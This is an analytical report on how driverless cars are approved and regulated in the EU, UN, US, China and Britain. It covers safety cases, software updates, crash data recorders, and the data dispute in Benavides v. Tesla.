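These audits checked processes, so they give some assurance that Waymo builds its safety case in an orderly way, but they did not establish that its cars drive safely. Waymo announced the results in November 2025, while it was replacing the software that had driven cars past school buses. About two months later, the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer. Trained people make mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't show that the audit of remote assistance was wrong, but reviewing training is no substitute for measuring how often agents answer correctly.

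The guidelines used in the assessment are not fully independent either. They came from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and Waymo says it has spent years helping to shape such practices.

Gatik, which develops driverless trucks, also announced an outside audit of its safety case and promised to publish the findings, according to Tech Brew (2024). Published findings would be more useful to outsiders than a statement that a company has passed.

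Assessors have had few agreed methods for judging the argument itself. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026), an SAE paper from April, proposes a three-stage method. Assessors trace a developer's argument to already reviewed safety cases, such as the open framework that Wagner co-wrote, and use a structured process to judge the quality of the evidence. Wagner applied the method to several developers' cases while they were still in progress, when gaps are cheaper to fix. Comparison with a reviewed case is a good way to find a missing branch of the argument, but it is less likely to reveal a hazard that the reviewed case also omits.

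### The Nimrod warning

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with another defence company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers.

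Because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, the people involved assumed it was "safe anyway" and treated its safety case as paperwork, according to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the consultants' fees exceeded £3 million. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed faults of military safety cases, including obscure language, little input from operators and "audits of process only".

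Two of these faults are a danger for driverless cars. Waymo's good crash record could lead people to the same belief that the cars are safe anyway, even near school buses. The published audits of Waymo's programmes mainly covered process.

Nimrod also illustrates a more general objection, that the people who write a safety case want it to succeed and so tend to look for evidence in its favour. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that the format encourages this confirmation bias, especially when a company writes the case after finishing the design. Favarò and colleagues accept that the criticism may apply to Waymo's format. It includes columns for limitations and counter-arguments, and separates writers from method owners, which is meant to reduce the bias. These measures probably help, but everyone involved still works for a company that wants to release its software. An assessor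 who gains nothing from approval would be a stronger check.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. The inquiry concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. It proposed renaming them "Risk Cases". The writers of a Risk Case for a robotaxi would start by listing every way it might drive past a school bus while children are crossing, instead of collecting reasons why it is safe near school buses. The feature for priority vehicles and the remote agent would both have belonged on that list.

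Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has done this, because few complete cases are public. Waymo's 2023 paper describes a method but includes neither the full argument nor the evidence. Wagner and Carlan published the top nine levels of their template, arguing that safety should not be a competitive advantage, but a template contains no test results. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a full case could reveal security weaknesses and trade secrets. They could still show the whole case to a regulator, or publish the claims, targets and indicator results without the sensitive details.

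The remaining criticism of safety cases is that a persuasive document can replace engineering. Favarò and colleagues concede that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system. A fixed list of tests, the obvious alternative, would be harder to get around with persuasive writing, but it would be incomplete, like any other specification of open-road driving. A car could pass every test and still fail near a bus. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness, so regulators would also struggle to agree on the list.

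Fixed tests and a safety case work better together. An authority can require every car to pass the school bus tests that everyone agrees on, and use the safety case to look for what those tests leave out. This works only if the authority has the expertise to find a defeater and the legal power to refuse approval when it finds one.

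## What must a driverless car satisfy before it may be used?

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of driverless car before it goes on sale or into service, and can refuse if the maker's evidence is not convincing. The American federal regulator, NHTSA, has no such power. It sets standards for brakes, lights and airbags but none for how a car drives itself. A company whose cars meet the existing standards therefore needs no federal permission to let software drive them.

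### Approval before sale, or the maker's word

Under type approval, the maker submits documents and sample vehicles to an authority, which checks them against the rules and approves the type. The maker must then keep building cars that match the approved type. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and starts selling them. NHTSA tests some models afterwards and can order a recall if it finds a defect.

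Self-certification suits requirements that anyone can measure. One test in the federal brake standard requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. The maker can run that test, NHTSA can repeat it, and both should get about the same result. Nobody has written a test like this for driving safely across a city.

Some American states add their own checks. California's are the best known:

| | EU type approval | US federal self-certification | California permits |
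|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the car may enter service | Approval authority, sometimes with a local transport authority | The maker | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and, for passenger services, its Public Utilities Commission |
| Checks on the driving software beforehand | Documents, audits and tests | None | Review of an application, after testing in stages |
| Checks afterwards | Reports to the authority, which can withdraw approval | Crash reports, defect investigations, recalls | Reports to the state, which can restrict or suspend a permit |

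Approval before use protects the public from faults that show up in documents and tests. It protects less against a failure that occurs once in a million miles, because an authority is unlikely to see it during an assessment. Self-certification gets new cars and repairs onto the road sooner, but it exposes other road users to any faults the maker has missed.

### From lane keeping to driverless cars

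The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common vehicle rules, makes UN Regulations under a 1958 treaty and Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China. Countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a system approved in Germany doesn't need a second approval in Japan. A GTR is a template with no force until a country writes it into its own law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The forum can adopt a UN Regulation by a qualified majority but needs consensus for a GTR, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026).

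In June 2020 the forum adopted UN Regulation 157, the first binding international rule for a Level 3 system. It let the system keep a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Because so few things happen on such roads, the regulation could set many requirements as numbers, including the ten seconds the car waits for a driver to take over.

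The EU's 2022 regulation covers vehicles that need no driver, while Level 3 cars remain under Regulation 157. As adopted, it applies to three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer's file must describe the operational design domain (ODD), the acceptance criteria and the fallback strategy, and include a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.

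A robotaxi service in Europe may need more than approval of its automated driving system (ADS). The rest of the vehicle needs approval too, and the European Commission left member states free to regulate traffic and local transport services. A city could still refuse to let a company with an approved car carry passengers. The Commission planned to adopt rules by July 2024 that would allow unlimited production, but the cap of 1,500 vehicles of each type a year still applies to most uses.

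On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26, which share most of their technical content. They cover automated driving from Level 3 upwards and are not tied to particular roads or services. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations, partly so they could apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

The United Nations notified governments of the new Regulation 185 on 30 July, and they have until about the end of January 2027 to object. The regulation takes effect then unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave too early a date, about a month after the article was published.

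### What Regulation 185 asks of a maker

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that will work in Hamburg. Under Regulation 185, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. It sets up a safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, assigns responsibility, trains staff and controls changes, from design until after the cars enter service. Auditors check it.
2. It describes the ODD.
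3. It tests the car in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and shows that each test environment is credible.
4. It submits a safety case, which argues from this evidence that the car is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human.
5. The authority reviews the case and checks whether the company has considered all reasonably foreseeable scenarios. It can ask for demonstrations or more tests.
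6. Once the cars are in service, the company monitors them and reports serious occurrences to the authority.

A safety case describes one version of a car, while the management system concerns the company that will keep changing that car. Reports from the road can show whether the safety case was right. For example, they might show that Hamburg's cars make far more emergency stops in tunnels than the company predicted.

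The rules also cover the driving itself, but only in general terms. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's commentary on the draft GTR, quotes one requirement: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The text sets no crash rate or braking distance. If another driver cuts in and the robotaxi brakes late and crashes, the maker and the authority have to decide whether the robotaxi's driving caused the crash.

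A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In its 2022 regulation, the European Commission combined tests with documentation because driving systems are so complex. Makers can also tune a car to a fixed set of tests, and a number written into law can stay wrong for years. For example, one of the careful-driver models in Regulation 157 braked later than ordinary drivers in the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues reconstructed.

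The text also had to be flexible for a diplomatic reason, because it had to suit both countries that approve vehicles before sale and countries that don't. The carmakers' association OICA praised it for connecting the two systems.

Under Regulation 185, authorities approve a vehicle, although many carmakers will probably buy their driving software from a specialist. In an October 2026 paper, the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered whether authorities could approve an automated driving system as a separate unit, as they do tyres and lamps, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A supplier could then avoid a fresh assessment for every model that uses its system. But the same software may brake well in a small car and badly in a heavy van, and a supplier might withhold information that the vehicle maker needs. The paper proposes testing the system in the vehicle even if it has separate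 approval.

### When the maker retrains the network

An authority can assess a trained network only if the network stays the same. If each car in a fleet of a thousand kept learning from its own trips, the authority would soon have a thousand different networks to assess. Regulated driving software therefore stays fixed between releases. The cars can still collect data for retraining, but the maker must have the retrained version assessed again and release it as a controlled update, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

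UN Regulation 156, also adopted in June 2020, governs such updates. An authority first audits the maker's update process. For each update, the maker then has to:

1. record which vehicles it is for and which software they already have;
2. work out whether it affects any approved system;
3. if it does, go back to the authority before release, which may have to extend the approval or grant a new one;
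4. protect the update from tampering, install it safely and inform the vehicle's user.

An identification number shows which approved software a car is running. The EU's 2022 regulation has its own version of this number for driving systems. An inspector can use the number to find a car with the wrong software, but it doesn't measure how well the software drives.

The manufacturer makes the judgement in step 2, which is hard when the software is a neural network. Waymo's August 2025 software release led some cars to drive past stopped school buses. If Regulation 156 had applied to that release, the company would probably have had to report a change to the prediction software. A new assessment would have found the fault only if testers had repeated the school bus tests and included cases where the software might classify the car as blocking the bus.

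Reassessment can also delay a repair. Suppose a faulty release causes a fleet to wrongly pass 20 school buses a week. If the authority takes four weeks to assess the correction, the fleet could wrongly pass another 80, unless the company keeps its cars away from school buses in the meantime. A four-week assessment of the faulty release before it was deployed might have prevented all of these errors.

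The Netherlands wants authorities to rely more on the maker's process here as well. On 22 October 2026 it proposed an organisational AI management system to work alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover training data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid re-approval of model updates. Corrections would then reach cars sooner, but so would faulty updates. It would be safer to waive re-approval only for updates that makers can quickly reverse and release to a few cars first, although a rare fault may not show up in a small release.

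End-to-end systems, which use a single model, are harder still to assess. In a paper submitted on 2 October 2026, Japan accepts that they respond flexibly to traffic and may cost less to introduce because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a system reaches a decision, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the cause of a crash. Japan wants the UN group to identify the issues and discuss whether these systems need their own rules before considering amendments. It doesn't propose any requirements yet.

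Rules that apply only to end-to-end systems would be hard to reconcile with the group's mandate, which calls for technology-neutral proposals. A neutral rule could require every maker to show that it can reproduce a decision and find the cause of a failure. Makers of modular systems would usually meet this requirement more easily, but a maker that found a way to do both with a single network could also comply.

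### China and Britain

China published GB 44721-2026, its mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 cars, buses and goods vehicles, on 30 July 2026. New types must comply by 1 July 2027 and existing models by 1 July 2028. China's delegate told the UN group in January that the national rule builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, such as where a failing car should stop.

China also requires its industry ministry to approve a model before it can be sold. In December 2025, before the standard existed, the ministry approved two Level 3 cars, each limited to certain roads and speeds.

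Britain applies UN Regulations, but its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires a car to be authorised as self-driving. To be authorised, the car must be able to drive itself safely and legally. A named company is then responsible for how the car drives, and a person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control. If nobody on board is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must run the service. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable.

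Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. The government needs detailed regulations to bring it in, which it plans to do in the second half of 2027. It brought forward one part, a permit scheme for taxi-like and bus-like services, aiming to start pilots in spring 2026. In 2026 it was still consulting on the safety principles that the Act requires.

### Federal rules in the United States

The existing federal standards apply mainly to a driverless car's hardware. A Waymo built on an ordinary car has a steering wheel, mirrors and a brake pedal, so its maker can certify it like any other car. A robotaxi built without a brake pedal doesn't comply, however well it drives, so its maker needs an exemption.

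The usual exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and the maker must show that the vehicle is about as safe as a compliant one. Nuro received the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle in 2020, for a small delivery robot with no room for people. In August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox a different exemption, for demonstrations of its robotaxi on public roads.

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the performance requirements for braking. The change would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Requiring a pedal in these vehicles makes little sense, but dropping the requirement would also remove one of the few occasions on which a maker has to ask NHTSA for permission before deployment.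 Nothing would replace that check until NHTSA had a standard for driving behaviour.

NHTSA is working on a safety standard for driverless cars. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wants makers to know with certainty whether their vehicles comply. This is almost the opposite of the approach in GTR 26, partly because federal law requires American safety standards to be specific and objective, and a requirement to present a convincing safety case is neither.

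NHTSA could, for example, specify a roadworks test in which cones close a lane and any car that enters it fails. Any laboratory could repeat the test, and a car that failed would plainly need more work. But a car could pass and still drive into a closed lane marked by barrels, a lorry with a flashing arrow or a worker with a flag. Testing more layouts would help, especially if makers didn't know in advance which ones NHTSA would use, but makers would then have less of the certainty that Morrison has promised.

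Until then NHTSA offers voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for comments on a new version, which will also be voluntary. The docket closes a year later unless NHTSA extends it. Possible chapters cover safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. These topics cover most of the situations in which American robotaxis have caused trouble.

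The United States supported GTR 26 but may not adopt it. Under the 1998 treaty, each member is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of the text, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write GTR 26 into its regulations, but expects it to influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

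### Bills in Congress

Two bills would bring safety cases into American law or limit the states' powers, but neither had passed by early December 2026.

Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February. It calls for federal safety standards by September 2027 and would let companies earn money from driverless vehicles during testing. It would also stop states from banning the manufacture, sale or introduction of driving systems "in whole or in part", as FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports. Requiring a state permit could count as a partial ban, so courts might have to decide whether California could keep its permit scheme. The bill cleared an early committee stage by 12 votes to 11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

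The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, is a $580 billion highway package with a section on driverless trucks. A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard, and makers would have to show through a safety case that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. A human would have to be on board trucks carrying dangerous goods and vehicles that mainly carry children.

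The bill keeps self-certification, so a maker would certify that its own safety case meets the standard (FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*). This could combine the weaknesses of the two systems, because the maker would have wide freedom in how it argued for safety, as in Europe, and might not need anyone outside the company to accept the argument before the trucks were used. Much would depend on how closely the department examined the cases it received.

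Campaigners quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) want Congress to abandon the package, partly because they object to a rapid rollout of untested driverless vehicles. The bill wouldn't authorise any truck by itself, because the department must first write its standard. The full House never voted on the bill, and the current highway law expires on 11 December. In *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), Land Line expects another extension, which would leave the matter to the Congress that meets on 3 January 2027. Both bills lapse if they haven't passed by then. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the House transportation committee, has said it won't start from scratch.

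### California's permits

Without a federal rule, a company's obligations depend on the state. Some states require permits or set testing conditions, and others forbid a vehicle to drive with nobody at the wheel, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). Texas had few requirements when Waymo began carrying passengers in Austin, but in 2025 it passed a law that requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles.

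California's DMV issues permits for three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry the public also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. The DMV's rules have long required an applicant for deployment to certify that it has tested its cars and is satisfied that they are safe. California therefore also starts from the maker's judgement, but by the deployment stage its officials can compare that judgement with the company's record on Californian roads.

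The state can also change the conditions later. When the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, the company could keep driving on other streets. A regulator that could only allow or ban the whole service might hesitate to act on a problem limited to freeways.

### Can an authority rely on the maker's evidence?

Supporters of process-based approval argue that the rules have to last longer than any one design. Regulation 185 doesn't require lidar, detailed maps or separate perception software, so a maker can change these without waiting for governments to rewrite it. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick welcomes this neutrality and expects common rules to prevent fragmented national approaches. Unlike a test result, which applies only to the version tested, a management system also applies to the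 next release.

One objection to official approval is that the authority mostly examines material the maker has selected. The maker chooses the scenarios, builds the simulator and writes the safety argument, and it usually knows far more about its software than the officials do. A company may also hide facts from a regulator, as Cruise did when it filed a false report with NHTSA. Even an honest maker can mislead the authority if it has overlooked a hazard and so has no evidence about it.

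Audits don't fully solve this, because it is easier to check that a procedure exists than that it works. Two July 2026 proposals to change the guidance on Regulation 185 would have made this problem worse. One would have removed the expectation that makers actively develop their staff's competence through structured training, and looked for training plans instead. The other would have cut the word "effective" from "effective communication channels". Its stated aim was to streamline the text, but an auditor who followed it could approve a reporting line that nobody uses.

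The regulation also has gaps. In September the UK found requirements with no matching provision for assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. The group had not resolved these by October. Guidance to help authorities interpret the text is due for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That is probably after the regulation takes effect, so the first authorities to receive applications may have only a draft to work from.

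Mutual recognition makes differences between authorities more serious. A maker can apply to whichever authority it prefers, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept the result. One lenient or inexperienced authority could therefore let vehicles with a weak safety case into many countries. When Switzerland asked whether certain provisions on authorities' competence bind the countries that receive approved vehicles, the UK replied that they bind only the authority that grants the approval. In October the European Commission proposed to harmonise the audits of management systems, which would reduce the risk from weak authorities. It also proposed that makers have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

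The objection also applies to American self-certification, which relies even more on the maker's word. Process-based approval at least requires someone outside the company to accept the evidence before the cars carry passengers. An authority can make that check much stronger by running some tests it chooses itself, which the EU's 2022 regulation already requires, and by asking for the maker's raw results as well as its summary. Both take engineers who understand machine-learned software, and authorities have to compete with the makers to hire them.

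## What do the cars record, and who can read it?

When a driverless car crashes, there is no driver to describe what happened. An investigator has to rely on witnesses, the damage and whatever the car recorded. The car's data usually come from three separate records:

| Record | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder (EDR) | Speed, braking and similar measurements for a few seconds around a crash | Anyone with the right tool and legal permission |
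| Data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) | When the automated driving system (ADS) was active, and events such as failures and emergency manoeuvres | Anyone with the right tool and legal permission |
| The maker's own logs | Camera, lidar and radar data, detected objects, planned paths, software messages | The maker, unless it shares them or a court orders it to |

Ordinary cars have EDRs too. The recorder constantly updates a brief record of measurements in temporary memory and saves that record when a crash triggers it to do so. The legal text on EUR-Lex requires the EDR to record any sensor failure, so that an investigator can tell why a reading is missing.

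An EDR can show that a car braked, but not necessarily whether a person or the software was driving. The DSSAD records which of them was driving. According to TRL, a British transport research company, it also helps investigators check whether the ADS followed the correct fallback procedure.

### The EU's list of events

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires a fully automated car to record 17 kinds of event while its ADS is active:

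- activation or restart of the ADS, and deactivation;
- requests from the ADS to remote staff, and requests or inputs from the staff;
- the start and end of an emergency operation;
- a detected collision, and the signal that triggers the EDR;
- the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, and arrival at a minimal risk condition;
- a failure of the ADS, and a failure of the vehicle;
- the start, end and abandonment of a lane change, and the start and end of an intentional lane crossing.

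For each event, the car stores the date, the time to within a second, the GPS position and, where appropriate, the reason. The record must also identify the software version, because a fleet's software may change several times before anyone investigates. Records of routine lane changes would soon fill the memory, so the car is required to keep them only if a collision, an emergency operation or a similar event follows within 30 seconds.

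The recommended capacity is 2,500 timestamps. A private car that recorded 14 a day would fill it in about six months, but a robotaxi that recorded 100 a day would fill it in 25 days. The car then overwrites the oldest entries first, subject to any legal rules on how long data must remain available. A wrecked car stops recording, so its last entries remain, but a robotaxi that returns to service after a minor crash could overwrite the evidence within a month unless somebody copies it.

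A passenger car's recorded data must survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's frontal and side crash tests and remain readable without the main power supply. The regulation sets no similar test for fire.

It also requires protection against manipulation, such as erasing data, but leaves the method to the maker. One common method adds a code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so anyone outside the company who holds a copy of the latest code can detect the alteration. This protects what the car recorded, but it can't add events the software never detected.

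### Images and near misses

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require cars to record measurements over time as well as the list of events. When a trigger such as a collision occurs, the car must save motion and sensor data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this includes images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash of 2018, the car's sensors first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, so such images would have covered the whole time from detection to impact. The images from after the trigger could help show what happened when a car moves again after a collision, as Cruise's did in 2023.

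UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The EU's own list does not require images, and the European Commission's March 2026 amendment did not change the list.

If a pedestrian jumps clear at the last moment, no collision triggers the recording. The European Commission therefore proposed another trigger, based on the time to collision. It argued over the idea with two industry associations, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for suppliers. GlobalAutoRegs lists a position paper from the associations on 31 October 2025, a Commission proposal on 5 November and two more Commission proposals on 2 December.

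Choosing a threshold is hard. With a trigger set at 1.5 seconds before a collision, a car travelling at 40 km/h would save images when a pedestrian stepped out 15 metres ahead, 1.35 seconds away. But a car creeping at 2 m/s towards a queue 2.5 metres ahead is 1.25 seconds from a collision, so it would save images too, and ordinary traffic jams would fill the memory.

How the car measures time to collision also matters. One of the December proposals covered a "Euclidean" time to collision, a name that suggests it uses straight-line distance. By that measure, two cars 40 metres apart, approaching in opposite lanes and each doing 50 km/h, are about 1.4 seconds from colliding, although they will pass safely. Using their predicted paths avoids this false alarm but relies on the car's own prediction, which may be what went wrong.

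The UN working group has moved near misses to a second phase. In March 2026, it still needed to clarify what "near miss" meant and how recording near misses would improve safety.

For the next version of the EDR rules, the group chose ten measurements a second instead of two. Regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing crashes, and here they prevailed over industry, which objected to the burden.

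### Reconstructing a crash

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a parked van, starts to pull out and then hits the van. Its event log might contain these entries:

| Time | Event | Recorded reason | What the entry does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | Lane change starts | Stationary vehicle ahead | Why the car did not wait behind the van |
| 14:03:10 | Lane change abandoned | Vehicle approaching in next lane | When the car first detected that vehicle, a motorcycle |
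| 14:03:10 | Emergency operation starts | Collision risk ahead | Whether the car could have braked sooner |
| 14:03:11 | Collision detected, EDR triggered | Frontal impact | Whether anyone was hurt |
| 14:03:12 | Minimal risk manoeuvre starts | Collision | Whether the car chose a safe place to stop |

The EDR also records the car's speed. Suppose it shows a steady 12 m/s until one second before the impact, then an even drop to 7 m/s. The car was slowing at 5 m/s² and covered 9.5 metres in that second. Stopping from 12 m/s at that rate takes 12²/(2 × 5) = 14.4 metres, so the car needed another 4.9 metres. It would have stopped short of the van if it had started braking about 0.4 seconds earlier.

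The event log alone could not show this, because its times may be off by a second. The EDR takes only two measurements a second, so it would give the start of braking to within half a second, which is longer than the delay that mattered.

The investigator now knows that the ADS was driving, tried to pass the van, aborted the manoeuvre and braked too late. Neither record shows why the learned planner pulled out in front of a motorcycle instead of waiting. The recorded reason, "stationary vehicle ahead", is only a label that programmers attached to the event.

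The maker's logs may help, since a list of detected objects would show whether the car had detected the motorcycle by 14:03:07. If it had, the mistake was probably in prediction or planning; otherwise, perception is the more likely cause.

### Replaying the decision

Engineers can also replay the recorded sensor data through the same software version in simulation. They first check that it makes the same choices as it did on the road, then change one thing at a time. For instance, they might make the software detect the motorcycle one second earlier. If the car then stays behind the van, late detection explains the crash, but if it still pulls out, they need to examine the planner.

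Replaying a recorded decision shows which inputs it depended on, but not how the planner would behave in other situations. The planner might respond correctly to an earlier detection in the replay and still pull out in front of a motorcycle on a bend.

A faithful replay requires the original sensor data, the software and whatever the software had stored from earlier moments, so fourteen seconds of images are not enough. In practice, usually only the maker can run one, so an outside investigator depends on the company whose product is under investigation.

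End-to-end models make it harder to replay a recorded scene with changes. In a modular system, engineers can move a motorcycle by changing its position in the list of objects. With a pure end-to-end network, they have to alter the camera images, and the network may react to flaws in the altered images.

These models also make recording rules harder to write. In February 2026 the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed provisions on "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs, but an end-to-end system may not output a list of objects. A maker could add one, but the network might not use it to choose a path.

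### Owners, police and privacy

Under the EU regulation, anyone with access to the car can read the recorded events through its standard diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. When someone reads the events together with the EDR data, the output omits the date, the clock time and anything that identifies the car or its owner. It gives each event's time relative to the crash, which is enough for a reconstruction.

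UN provisions summarised by GlobalAutoRegs call for data to be accessible through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are stored in the car or elsewhere. A car with manual controls must display when the automated driving system (ADS) was on or off, with limits on access to the exact times. This could help an owner whom the police accuse of an offence that occurred while the ADS was driving.

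In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others can read it only with consent, under a court order or under one of a few exceptions, such as the one for federal safety investigations. The Act does not cover video that a car has already sent to its maker. It also does little to help someone hit by a robotaxi get the data, because the owner who controls it is usually the robotaxi's operator.

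Federal investigators can demand company data, but they may need the company's help to find and interpret it. Jim Hall, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said the board's access to data from computer-driven vehicles might need more legal protection, according to Fortune (2018).

Police can use a warrant to get a car's recordings, and some have already obtained robotaxi video to investigate crimes that had nothing to do with the cars. A fleet with cameras on every side can therefore serve as a surveillance network. Even without video, a private car's list of times and positions can reveal where its owner lives, works and worships.

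European data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data. German law, for example, requires the deletion of certain automated driving data after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. Early deletion protects privacy but can destroy evidence. In the best-known American dispute over such data, the plaintiffs made their first formal request to the maker four years after the crash.

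### Benavides v. Tesla

That case concerned Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance feature, so a human was responsible for driving throughout. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

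Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which included video and other sensor data. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. The police did not know that Tesla had the snapshot.

David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, testified that a Tesla lawyer told him what to write in his request for data. The company then sent him call logs and the owner's manual, but not the snapshot, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025). In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot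 computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had found camera video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot. It said it had searched its servers by the two identification numbers it normally used, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

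In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the police. A hacker known as greentheonly examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, found the deleted data within minutes and also found the server's confirmation. Tesla then admitted it had held the snapshot all along.

The plaintiffs asked the court to penalise Tesla by deciding the case in their favour. Judge Beth Bloom refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent, but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data. Electrek presents the same events as a deliberate cover-up. The judge's finding carries more weight, but she applied a very high standard of proof for bad faith and ruled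 three months before the trial.

Both sides used the recovered data at trial. A video made from the data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet planned a path straight through both. Tesla's lawyer argued that this showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Tesla also said that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs emphasised that the car gave no warning to take over, and that its map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering.

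The choice of record affects conclusions about whether the car could have stopped. At 62 mph, the car would cover 170 feet in less than two seconds. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², it would still have hit the SUV at about 33 mph. The plaintiffs also said that the radar log would show a detection from more than 350 feet, which would have left enough room to stop. A radar detection doesn't prove that the software could have recognised the SUV as an obstacle at that distance, but an investigator with only the video would not have known to ask whether it could.

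In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has called the dispute over the data irrelevant, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict.

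Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, the plaintiffs filed their answer in September, and on 9 November Tesla was still urging the appeal court to throw out the verdict.

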